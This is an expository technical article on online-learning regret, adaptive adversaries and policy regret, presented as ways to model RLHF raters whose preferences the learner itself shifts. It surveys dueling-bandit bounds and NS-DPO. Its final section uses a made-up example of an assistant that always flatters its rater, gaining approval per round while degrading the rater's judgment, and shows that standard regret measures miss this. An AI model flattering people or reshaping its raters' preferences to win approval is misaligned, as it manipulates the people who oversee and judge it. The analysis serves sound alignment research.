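# Policy regret and adaptive adversaries as a model of preference drift caused by the learner

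## What do regret and an adaptive adversary mean when a model learns from human preferences?

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Much of what people ask of a language model, such as a summary, some advice or a joke, has no list of correct answers to train on, but most people can say which of two attempts they like better. Developers collect these comparisons, fit a model of what people like, and train the system to produce outputs that score well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Theorists who want guarantees for it often borrow from online learning, the branch of machine learning focused on algorithms that must act and learn at the same time. Online learning usually measures an algorithm by its *regret*, which is roughly how much worse it did than some alternative it could have followed.

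Someone who reads a model's answers every day for a year may come to like different answers than they did at first, and the model then trains on preferences it helped to form.

### The preference-learning loop

The *learner* is the algorithm or model that chooses outputs and updates on feedback. A *rater* is any person or system whose judgments train the learner, such as a paid annotator, an ordinary user, or another AI acting as judge. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) describes the online version of this feedback loop. It starts with a base model and a reward model, a function that scores each response and initially gives every response a zero. Each round then goes as follows.

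1. A prompt arrives and the current model generates two responses to it.
2. A rater picks one.
3. The learner adds the prompt, the pair and the choice to its record and refits the reward model on the whole record.
4. The learner reweights the base model towards responses with higher scores, and the reweighted model generates the next pair.

In step 4, the new probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the base model times $e^{\eta \hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is the fitted score and $\eta$ sets how strongly the score affects the probability. With $\eta = 1$, if one response scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7.

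An offline learner, by contrast, works from a fixed log of comparisons that its own updates cannot change. Online, the model determines which pairs the rater sees. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that this sampling is usually passive, with pairs drawn at random from the current model's outputs. This is a mild form of feedback from learner to data, because it changes the questions but not how the rater answers them. In Kang's setup, the rater's answers follow the same law of choice in every round. The difficulty arises when earlier outputs change how a rater would answer *the same question* today.

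To get from choices to scores, the learner needs a model of how raters choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives, the probability that a rater prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

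where $r$ is the reward. Say the two responses have rewards 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the first response wins about 73% of the time. Rewards of 7 and 6 would give the same answer, since only the difference enters. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If the rater's taste then shifts so that the first response's reward falls from 2 to 0, its win probability drops to 0.27. When a learner pools equal numbers of comparisons from before and after the shift, each response wins half the time, so the learner fits a reward difference of zero, which is wrong for the rater both before and after the shift.

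The reward $r$ summarizes how raters choose, not how good the response is, and "preference" here refers only to those choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preference labels are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure. A labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

### Loss, comparator and regret

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ an opponent picks a number $y_t$ between 0 and 1, the player guesses $x_t$, and the player then pays the squared difference $(x_t - y_t)^2$. That payment is the *loss*, in general written $\ell_t(x_t)$. If nothing limits how the opponent picks, no strategy can promise a small total loss. What a strategy can promise is to do nearly as well as some *comparator*, an alternative $u$ that faces the same numbers:

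$$\text{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

When $u$ is the best single choice in hindsight, this is *external regret* (many authors say "static regret", or just "regret").

In preference learning, the action $x_t$ can be a response or a policy, meaning a rule for responding to any prompt. The loss can be the reward the learner gave up. Kang, for instance, takes the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest and measures how far its true reward falls short of the best response's. A comparator might be "always answer briefly", or one fixed model the developer could have deployed from the start.

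A player succeeds if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$. For the guessing game, Orabona proves that a simple strategy, guessing the average of all the numbers so far, has regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$ on any sequence. That is at most 32 after a thousand rounds, or 0.03 a round, and at most 60 after a million, or 0.00006 a round. The player's average loss approaches that of the best fixed guess, even though the player doesn't know that guess in advance. This is why Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, count sublinear regret as "learning". If regret were $0.1\,T$ instead, the player's average loss would still be 0.1 higher than that of the best fixed guess after a million rounds.

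Low regret does not imply low loss, though. Suppose the opponent alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. The best fixed guess is one half, which loses 0.25 in every round, and a player with zero external regret does equally badly forever. When the target moves, a fixed comparator is a weak standard. *Dynamic regret* lets the comparator move too:

$$\text{D-Regret}_T(u_1, \dots, u_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t).$$

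Dynamic regret reduces to regret against a fixed comparator if all the $u_t$ are equal, as *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) notes. A comparator that alternates in step with the alternating opponent has zero loss, so the player who always guesses one half has dynamic regret of $0.25\,T$.

Nobody can keep dynamic regret sublinear against every moving comparator. The difficulty depends on how far the comparator travels, which theorists measure by its path length $\sum_{t \ge 2} \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert$. Orabona describes an algorithm, ADER, that runs several copies of gradient descent side by side with different step sizes and learns which mixture of them to trust. For convex losses of bounded slope on a bounded set, its dynamic regret is sublinear whenever the path length grows more slowly than $T$. The alternating comparator travels a distance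 of 1 every round, so the guarantee is empty there. (Guarantees for preference learning often cap the movement of the preferences themselves, with a "variation budget".)

*Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) separates two reasons why losses change from round to round, random sampling and real change in the environment, and warns that comparing with each round's best action can be too pessimistic. For example, the Bradley–Terry rater from before, with rewards 2 and 1, picks the worse response 27% of the time without any change of taste. No learner could match a comparator that anticipated every one of these random picks. The moving comparator should instead follow the best action under each round's preferences, that is, under the rewards.

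### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

In all these formulas the loss in round $t$ depends on the action in round $t$ and nothing earlier. To model a rater who reacts, the notation has to let the past in. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, do it by giving each loss function the whole history of actions as its input:

$$f_t(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t) \in [0,1].$$

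The adversary, meaning whatever generates the losses, fixes all these functions before the first round. It can still react, because each function already specifies a response to every possible history.

An adversary is *oblivious* if the earlier actions make no difference. Formally, for all histories $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and $x'_1, \dots, x'_{t-1}$,

$$f_t(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, x_t) = f_t(x'_1, \dots, x'_{t-1}, x_t).$$

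Without this restriction the adversary is *adaptive*. In between stand adversaries with a *memory bound* $m$, for which only the last $m$ actions before the current one can matter:

$$f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t) = f_t(x'_1, \dots, x'_{t-m-1}, x_{t-m}, \dots, x_t).$$

An oblivious adversary has $m = 0$, and a general adaptive one has no finite bound on $m$. Feng and Loh use memory of size $m$ to mean that the loss depends on the $m+1$ most recent actions, including the current one. Some other papers count the current action as part of $m$.

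As a toy case, take a rater who judges each answer partly by contrast with the one before. The losses are invented:

| Previous answer | Loss of a short answer now | Loss of a long answer now |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Long | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A short answer has a loss of 0.2 or 0.6, depending only on the answer just before it, so the rater is not oblivious and $m = 1$. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives a similar example from finance. An investor who holds one stock at a time, in small amounts, does not move prices, so the market is an oblivious adversary. If every trade carries a fixed commission, the day's loss also depends on yesterday's holding, so again $m = 1$.

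The investor can look up how every other stock did, which is called full-information feedback. Under *bandit* feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. A rater's choice gives only noisy evidence about which of two responses was better, without a loss value for either.

With histories in the notation, external regret against a fixed action $y$ becomes

$$\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t) - f_t(X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}, y)\right],$$

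where the $X_t$ are capitals because the learner may randomise. The comparator's action goes into the last slot only. Everything before it is still the learner's own history, so the formula credits the comparator with reactions that the learner provoked. Against an oblivious adversary this is harmless, since the earlier slots have no effect. Against an adaptive one it is a real choice, and Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which puts the comparator's actions into every slot, as the alternative.

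An adaptive adversary need not have bad intentions. The term "adversary" comes from worst-case analysis, where a theorem about a type of adversary holds for every pattern of losses of that type, whether or not the losses are chosen to hurt the learner. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) illustrates adaptive adversaries with ordinary customers. A shop's pricing algorithm offers a discount on a new product, people try it, grow to like it and tell their friends, and later more of them will pay full price. Those customers are formally an adaptive adversary, even though their reaction helps the shop. A rater who warms to a model's style over time is one too. Because a worst-case theorem must also cover the most harmful patterns, it may be more pessimistic than any real group of raters warrants.

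### Two kinds of drift

*Exogenous drift* is a change in preferences that the learner did not cause. *Contextual Bandits for adapting to changing User preferences over time* (2020) gives the example of an article recommender during the COVID-19 pandemic, when readers turned to health and medical stories. They would have done so whatever the recommender had shown them. *Learner-induced drift* is a change that the learner's past outputs cause, as when an algorithm that selects a site's news stories gradually alters what readers like to read.

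When drift is purely exogenous, $f_t$ may differ arbitrarily from $f_{t-1}$, but the learner's earlier actions do not affect the value of $f_t$, so the adversary is oblivious. When the learner induces drift, its earlier actions do affect that value, and the adversary is adaptive.

Telling them apart in practice is harder, because the difference lies in what would have happened under other outputs, which a chart of ratings over time doesn't show. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, approximate the missing comparison with "natural" preference shifts, meaning how users' preferences would have evolved under a recommender that shows random items. Their simulation compared a recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement with one that optimised only for the next click. When they measured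 engagement by the preferences users had by then, the first scored 7.49 and the second 5.71. When they used the preferences the same users would have had under random recommendations, the first scored −1.09 and the second 2.01. The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would be rewarded. Random items can influence people too, so "natural" shifts only approximate what would happen without a learner. Still, the example shows that a learner can score better on the preferences it has produced and worse on the ones it displaced.

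*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the same point about AI systems in general. It replaces the single fixed reward function in the standard model of sequential decisions with a set of possible reward functions, which can change over time and which the AI's actions can influence.

It is unclear what a regret guarantee is worth when the learner has helped shape the raters who judge it. One proposal is to treat those raters as an adaptive adversary and judge the learner by policy regret, which compares it with an alternative policy facing the raters that policy would itself have produced. Whether this works depends partly on mathematics, namely which guarantees carry over and how long a rater memory they allow, and partly on how real people react to what models show them. Even then, a learner may achieve low policy regret by making people easier to please,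 in which case it is not obvious that low regret is desirable.

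## What do existing guarantees for preference learning assume about the rater?

Regret guarantees for preference learning are of two main kinds. Some assume that raters' preferences never change. Others allow change and give a bound that grows with the amount of it, whatever the cause. Neither kind models the effect of the learner's outputs on raters' preferences. But at least one of the proofs seems to hold even when raters react to the learner, while another would fail, so it helps to identify exactly where each proof relies on an assumption about the rater.

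### Fixed preferences

The online learner described earlier reweights a base model towards responses with higher fitted scores. That reweighting is the solution to an optimisation problem, which trades reward against distance from the base model. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective for a policy $\pi$ as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R^*(x,a)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

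where $x$ is a prompt, $a$ a response, $R^*$ the true reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the base model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x))$ over the responses that $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. Developers add this penalty, known as KL regularisation, partly because preference training tends to erode abilities that the model had before.

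Suppose the base model gives two responses equal probability, their true rewards are 2 and 1, and $\eta = 1$. The best policy under this objective generates the better response 73% of the time. It keeps some probability on the worse one because the added penalty for moving further from the base model would exceed the extra reward.

*KL-regularised regret* is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the best possible $J$ and $J$ for the learner's policy. A learner can incur this regret even when it ranks the responses correctly, if it overestimates the difference in reward between them. If the learner in the example estimates the difference as 3 instead of 1, it generates the better response 95% of the time. Its average reward rises from 1.73 to 1.95, but the penalty rises by more, so $J$ ends up 0.17 below the optimum.

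The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues fits a reward function to all the feedback so far, adds a bonus to responses about which the data say little, and reweights the base model by the total. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most of order

$$\eta \, d \, \log(NT/\delta).$$

$N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $d$ measures how often the learner's reward estimate can still be wrong on a new prompt and response after fitting all the old ones. Earlier analyses of such algorithms obtained regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ by summing the learner's errors in estimating the reward. Zhao and colleagues show that, with the KL penalty, a small error adds only about its square to the regret, so they can sum squared errors instead. If the error in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$, the errors over a million rounds sum to about 2,000 and their squares to about 14.

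The feedback in this theorem is a noisy reward for a single response, not a choice between two. Zhao and colleagues say that standard techniques extend the result to preferences.

Kang studies the greedy version of the loop, which has no bonus, and asks less of the learner. Kang's measure, mentioned in the previous section, is called *temperature-zero regret* and scores only the response $\hat a(x)$ with the highest fitted reward:

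$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[R^*(x, a^*(x)) - R^*(x, \hat a(x))\big],$$

where $a^*(x)$ is the truly best response. (Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a language model samples, and at zero it always gives its top choice.) The overconfident learner in the example has a temperature-zero regret of zero, since it ranks the two responses correctly.

Kang proves that the expected total of this regret stays below a constant however many rounds the loop runs. Wu and colleagues' corresponding bound for the greedy loop, which is for KL-regularised regret, grows with $\log T$. Kang's constant bound relies on two main assumptions. The true reward function must be among the learner's candidates, and under every candidate the best response to a prompt must beat all others by at least some fixed margin.

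These results depend mainly on the margin, which means that a candidate's regret is either zero or above some minimum. Any candidate with positive regret also predicts raters' choices measurably worse than the true reward function does, so enough comparisons will rule it out. Kang shows that the expected regret of a learner trained on a fixed log shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. An exponentially shrinking series has a finite sum, which gives the intuition for the online result. The margin is a demanding condition for language, though, because the best answer and a close paraphrase of it may be almost equally good.

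In both papers the assumption about raters sits in the line that generates the feedback. Zhao and colleagues write the reward that the learner observes in round $t$ as

$$r_t = R^*(x_t, a_t) + \epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. Kang draws the rater's choice $Y_t$ between the responses $\mathbf{A}_t$ from

$$Y_t \sim P^*(\cdot \mid X_t, \mathbf{A}_t).$$

Neither $R^*$ nor $P^*$ has a subscript $t$ or takes earlier responses as an input. The learner's past affects which responses raters see but not how they judge them, so these raters are oblivious by construction. They don't drift for outside reasons either. Refitting on the whole record, with the oldest label given as much weight as the newest, is therefore justified for both learners.

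Kang's bound is on temperature-zero regret, which is measured only on the top-ranked response, but raters see randomly sampled responses throughout learning. If seeing responses changes raters' preferences, these samples cause the change, and the bound leaves them out.

### Preferences that drift

Work on changing preferences mostly uses a simpler setting, the *dueling bandit*. The learner has $K$ options, say ten styles of answer. Each round it picks two and learns only which one the rater preferred. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, describe the rater in round $t$ by a matrix $P_t$, whose entry $P_t(a,b)$ is the probability that option $a$ beats option $b$. If the learner picks $k$ and $k'$, its regret in that round against a comparator $j_t$ is

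$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_t(j_t,k) + P_t(j_t,k') - 1\big).$$

A comparator that would beat each of the learner's picks 60% of the time gives a regret of 0.1. The total is a dynamic regret because $j_t$ may change from round to round.

The matrix now has a subscript, and without some limit on how it changes no learner could keep up. Saha and Gupta use two measures of change. *Switching variation* counts the rounds in which the matrix differs at all from the one before:

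$$S = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}[P_t \neq P_{t-1}].$$

*Continuous variation* adds up the sizes of the changes, taking the largest change in any entry each time:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{a,b} \big|P_t(a,b) - P_{t-1}(a,b)\big|.$$

A cap on $V_T$ is a *variation budget*. In the previous section, the rater's chance of choosing one response over another fell from 0.73 to 0.27. If the change happens overnight, $S = 1$ and $V_T = 0.46$. If it happens in a thousand small steps, $S = 1{,}000$ but $V_T$ is still 0.46. Switching variation therefore suits rare, abrupt changes, and continuous variation suits slow ones.

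Leaving out constants and logarithms, Saha and Gupta prove dynamic regret of order

$$\sqrt{SKT} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

Here $S$ counts the stretches between switches, so fixed preferences have $S = 1$. With ten options, a million rounds and $S = 10$, the first expression is 10,000, or 0.01 a round. With $V_T = 10$, the second is about 46,000, or 0.05 a round. Regret is sublinear as long as $S$ or $V_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. Saha and Gupta also show that no algorithm can improve on these orders of growth in the worst case. Their hard examples divide the rounds into $S$ blocks. Each block has a new, randomly chosen best option that beats the others only slightly more than half the time, so the learner has to search again in every block.

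Reaching these rates requires knowing $S$ or $V_T$ beforehand, because the learner's step sizes depend on them. If $S$ is unknown, the guarantee weakens to $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is about 32,000 in the example instead of 10,000.

### Two players inside one learner

The algorithm behind these rates runs two copies of EXP3, a standard bandit method, against each other. Each copy supplies one of the two options in every duel.

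1. Each player keeps a weight for every option. All the weights start equal.
2. Each player draws an option, mostly in proportion to the weights and occasionally at random.
3. The rater compares the two options. The player whose option wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.
4. Each player divides its reward by the probability with which it had drawn that option, and multiplies the option's weight by an exponential of the result. The division compensates options that rarely get a turn.
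5. Each player adds a small share of its total weight to every option.

Each player's goal is to win, so each shifts towards options that beat whatever the other has been choosing. If preferences stay fixed for long enough, both should settle on the best option. The last step helps the players adapt when preferences drift. Without it, an option that had lost for 100,000 rounds would have a tiny weight, and the players would respond very slowly if raters came to prefer it.

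The $V_T$ rate comes from balancing regret from learning against regret from drift. The argument divides the $T$ rounds into blocks of length $\Delta$. Regret against the best fixed option is of order $\sqrt{K\Delta}$ in each block, or $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$ over all $T/\Delta$ blocks. Letting the comparator move within blocks adds regret of order $V_T\Delta$. Longer blocks reduce the first term but increase the second. The two are equal at $\Delta = K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, where each is $V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In the example with ten options, a million rounds and $V_T = 10$, a block lasts about 4,600 rounds. In effect, the learner gathers evidence over a window of that length and discounts older evidence.

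### Counting only the changes that matter

A developer will rarely know in advance how often preferences will change. $S$ and $V_T$ can also be large because of changes that don't affect which option is best. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with three options. The first beats each of the others 55% of the time. When the other two are compared, one is certain to win, and the winner switches every round. The matrix therefore changes every round, and $S$ and $V_T$ are both about as large as $T$, even though the first option is always the best choice.

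Kleine Buening and Saha count only changes of the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other one more than half the time. The count in their example is zero. If the winner changes $S^{CW}$ times, their algorithm has regret of order

$$K\sqrt{(S^{CW}+1)\,T}$$

up to logarithms, and it doesn't need to know $S^{CW}$. In exchange, the bound grows with $K$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$, and every round's preferences must have a Condorcet winner, which they won't if raters prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$.

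The algorithm keeps a list of good options and draws its pairs at random from the options it is still considering. It removes an option once that option has lost to another by more than chance would explain, and when the list is empty it starts again with all the options. Because an option removed early may later become the best one, the algorithm also brings every option back for trials that start at random times and last for random lengths, which Kleine Buening and Saha call replays.

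Even a change of winner can be harmless if it is brief or if the old winner remains nearly as good. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, therefore count only significant shifts. A shift is significant when no safe option is left, meaning that every option has built up regret of at least $\sqrt{K \times \text{length of the stretch}}$ over some stretch of rounds since the last significant shift.

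They find that a Condorcet winner in every round is not enough to get a good bound in these terms. In their counterexample, a coin toss in each round chooses between two opposite sets of preferences over three options. Under heads, the first option is best and always beats the third, and under tails the reverse holds. The second option is always almost exactly as good as the best one, so a learner that stuck with it would have next to no regret. But averaged over the coin tosses, every duel is 50–50, so the learner can't find out which option is the safe one. For any algorithm, there is a version of this example in which its regret is at least $T/8$, even though no significant shift occurs.

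Better guarantees are possible if preferences meet two conditions. When $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, $a$ must beat $c$ by at least the larger of those two margins, and by no more than their sum. Under these conditions, Suk and Agarwal prove regret of order $\sqrt{K(\tilde L+1)T}$ up to logarithms, where $\tilde L$ is the number of significant shifts, which the learner need not know. (Kleine Buening and Saha had a similar result with $K$ in place of $\sqrt{K}$.) Bradley–Terry raters, the usual model in RLHF, meet both conditions, so regret stays low even if their preferences drift constantly, as long as some option stays safe throughout.

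### Do these proofs rule out raters who react?

The motivating examples in this work are of exogenous drift. Saha and Gupta mention the season, the time of day and a user's location, and in their simulations preferences follow a random walk that doesn't depend on the learner's choices. The three dueling-bandit papers differ in whether their theorems also cover drift that the learner causes.

Saha and Gupta say only that the matrices $P_t$ are "chosen adversarially", which leaves open whether the adversary must choose them all before the first round or may respond to earlier rounds. Their proof seems to allow responses. Its key step averages over one player's draw in round $t$ with all earlier rounds held fixed, so $P_t$ may depend on those rounds. The proof has to allow this kind of dependence anyway, because each player's opponent is the other player, who adapts. If raters do react, however,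 the bound still compares the learner with options evaluated on the matrices that the learner's own picks helped produce, and $S$ and $V_T$ also depend on those picks.

Kleine Buening and Saha also describe the preferences as generated adversarially, but their proof implicitly assumes an oblivious adversary. They calculate the probability that a replay will arrive in time when an option still on the list is losing heavily to a new winner that the algorithm eliminated earlier. That calculation treats the timing of the losses as fixed, independent of the random draws that schedule the replays. The final bound likewise treats the rounds in which the winner changes as fixed. Raters who changed their minds in response to a replay could shift both, and the proof as written would no longer hold.

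Suk and Agarwal assume an oblivious adversary in their impossibility result, which makes it stronger because even raters who ignore the learner can defeat every algorithm. For their positive result, they let the matrix change arbitrarily from round to round but don't specify whether it may respond to the learner. Their algorithm schedules random replays much as ANACONDA does, so it plausibly needs an oblivious adversary for the same reason.

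### Discounting old labels

Language-model developers often train on a log of comparisons that people made over a long period, which is a different problem from choosing between ten options. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) addresses drift in such logs with non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO).

Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the fact that a KL-regularised policy reveals the reward behind it: the more a policy raises the probability of a response relative to the base model, the higher the reward must be. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $a$ and a rejected response $a'$, the implied difference in reward is

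$$h_\theta(x,a,a') = \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a'\mid x)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\tau$ plays the part of $1/\eta$. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. NS-DPO lets the reward depend on time and gives older choices less weight:

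$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i,a_i')\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the $i$-th label, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label 50 steps older than the newest gets about 8% as much weight. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches DPO.

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified class of policies with $d$ parameters. They again assume a variation budget $B_T$, which the learner has to know, but this one caps the total movement of the best policy's parameters, $\sum_t \lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert_2 \le B_T$, instead of the movement of win probabilities. With $n$ comparisons spread over the whole period, the policy's expected reward under *present* preferences falls short of the optimal policy's by at most order $d\,B_T^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. This is a single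 shortfall at the end, not a sum over rounds, because the learner doesn't act while the comparisons are being collected. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times under the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for fixed preferences.

The theorem also suggests setting the forgetting factor to $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, which is 0.94 for eight parameters, 100 time steps and a budget of 3. A larger budget makes $\gamma$ smaller, so the learner forgets faster.

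In their main experiments, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, on datasets whose labels they had made drift over 100 time steps. They then measured how often the trained model's ranking of two responses matched the preferences at the end of that period.

- In one dataset, built from international opinion surveys, the preferred answers moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, against about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the date of each label to the prompt made no meaningful difference.
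- Another dataset had 10,000 training pairs and an abrupt change. One reward model supplied the labels up to step 51, 66 or 81, and a different one supplied them from then on. The later the change and the more labels it reversed, the further DPO fell behind, because most of its data reflected the old preferences. On this dataset and the next, the gap reached as much as 20 percentage points.
- A third dataset, with 15,000 training pairs, switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. When the switch was gradual, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points.

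When preferences didn't drift, NS-DPO did as well as DPO, so discounting did little harm. The survey result is modest, given that guessing would score 50%. All of these drifts are artificial, so the experiments test whether the method can follow a drift that the researchers designed, rather than how people's preferences really change.

Son and colleagues attribute preference drift to "external factors", such as changes in the environment and social influence. Their experiments likewise use a schedule that determines every label before training begins. They don't state obliviousness as a separate assumption, but the offline setting implies it, because the learner's outputs can't change existing labels.

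In a real log, some of the drift in the labels could be the model's doing if the raters had spent months using earlier versions of it. NS-DPO would handle that drift as it would a change in fashion, by moving towards whatever raters prefer now. Son and colleagues explicitly prioritise present preferences. They also expect the method to adapt easily to online training. Raters would then see the model's outputs before giving their later labels, so the drift might no longer be external.

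## What goes wrong with these guarantees when the learner itself causes the drift?

A learner can have zero dynamic regret when facing a rater whose preferences shifted only once, and still earn far less approval than it would have earned by behaving differently from the start. This is because all the regret measures in the previous section evaluate the comparator on the preferences that raters actually had, which the learner helped to produce if it caused the drift.

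### An assistant that flatters

Suppose an assistant answers one question per round and can either flatter the rater or be candid. The rater's chance of approving depends on this answer and on the one before it (the numbers are invented):

| Previous answer | Approval of flattery now | Approval of candour now |
|---|---|---|
| Candid, or none yet | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Flattery does better than candour in both rows. But it puts the rater in the bottom row for the next round, where every answer does worse than in the top row.

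Over 1,000 rounds, an assistant that always flatters can expect 0.9 approvals in the first round and 0.5 in each of the other 999, for a total of 500.4. An assistant that is always candid can expect 0.8 in every round, for a total of 800. Constant flattery therefore earns 299.6 fewer approvals, or about 0.3 fewer per round. The best possible sequence of answers is candid for 999 rounds and flatters in the last, which earns 800.1, only 0.1 more than constant candour.

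Dynamic regret doesn't measure this loss. Flattery is the best action under each round's preferences, so the always-flattering assistant has a dynamic regret of exactly zero. The preferences shift only once, after the first round, and no approval rate changes by more than 0.6. With so little drift, the dueling-bandit bounds would be close to their best, and the refined drift measures that count only changes of the best option would be zero.

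Comparisons may hide the problem even more than approvals do. A rater who sees both kinds of answer side by side will usually pick the flattering one both before and after the shift, so the record of choices doesn't show that the rater now likes both answers less.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues proposed *policy regret* for cases like this. In the notation from before, external regret and policy regret against a constant action $y$ are

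$$\text{External regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right],$$

$$\text{Policy regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The first term, the loss that the learner really incurred, is the same in both. In the second term, external regret puts $y$ into the last slot only, while policy regret puts it into every slot, so that the environment reacts to $y$ from the first round on. (The expectation disappears there because a constant sequence involves no random choices.)

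If the loss is one minus the chance of approval, the flattering assistant gives these totals:

| What fills the slots | Expected approvals in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Flattery throughout (the learner) | 500.4 |
| Candour in the last slot, flattery before it | 200.6 |
| Candour throughout | 800 |

External regret uses the middle row to score candour, which gets 299.8 fewer approvals there than flattery. The best constant comparator is therefore flattery itself, and external regret is zero. Policy regret uses the bottom row and comes to 299.6.

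Arora and colleagues point out that no learner could do what the middle row describes. The rater would have to react to flattery while the assistant secretly gave candid answers.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, gives a version for learners that choose whole policies, which is closer to how a developer deploys a model:

$$\text{PR}(T) = \max_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{\pi^*}\big(R_\infty(\pi^*)\big) - V^{\pi^t}(g^t)\Big].$$

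Here $\pi^t$ is the learner's policy in round $t$, $g^t$ is the environment's reaction, and $V$ is the expected reward of a policy under a reaction. The *stationary response* $R_\infty(\pi^*)$ is the reaction the environment settles into once $\pi^*$ has been in place for as long as the environment's memory lasts. This version leaves out the comparator's settling-in period, so constant flattery would score 500 instead of 500.4, and constant candour would still score 800.

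### Raters the learner has already changed

A learner that tries candour now and then might be expected to discover its mistake. It won't, if it tries candour on a rater who is used to flattery. Suppose the assistant flatters with probability $p$ in each round, independently of the past. The approval rates that it observes will then be

$$0.9 - 0.4p \;\text{ for flattery} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 - 0.6p \;\text{ for candour}.$$

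At $p = \tfrac12$ these are 0.7 and 0.5. A learner that moves towards the better-scoring option will flatter more, which widens the gap between the two scores from 0.2 to 0.3. Each update correctly follows the data but lowers the learner's average approval, which falls from 0.6 to 0.5 overall.

EXP3 corrects for rarely chosen options by dividing each reward by the probability of choosing that option, but this doesn't help when the learner causes the drift. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a two-round example in which the round-2 loss is 0 if the two actions match and 1 if they differ. If the learner plays action 1 in round 1, then action 0 has a loss of 1 in round 2, whereas a learner that played action 0 in both rounds would have a round-2 loss of 0. Reweighting by the probability of the second action alone estimates the loss of 1, but policy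 regret uses the loss of 0.

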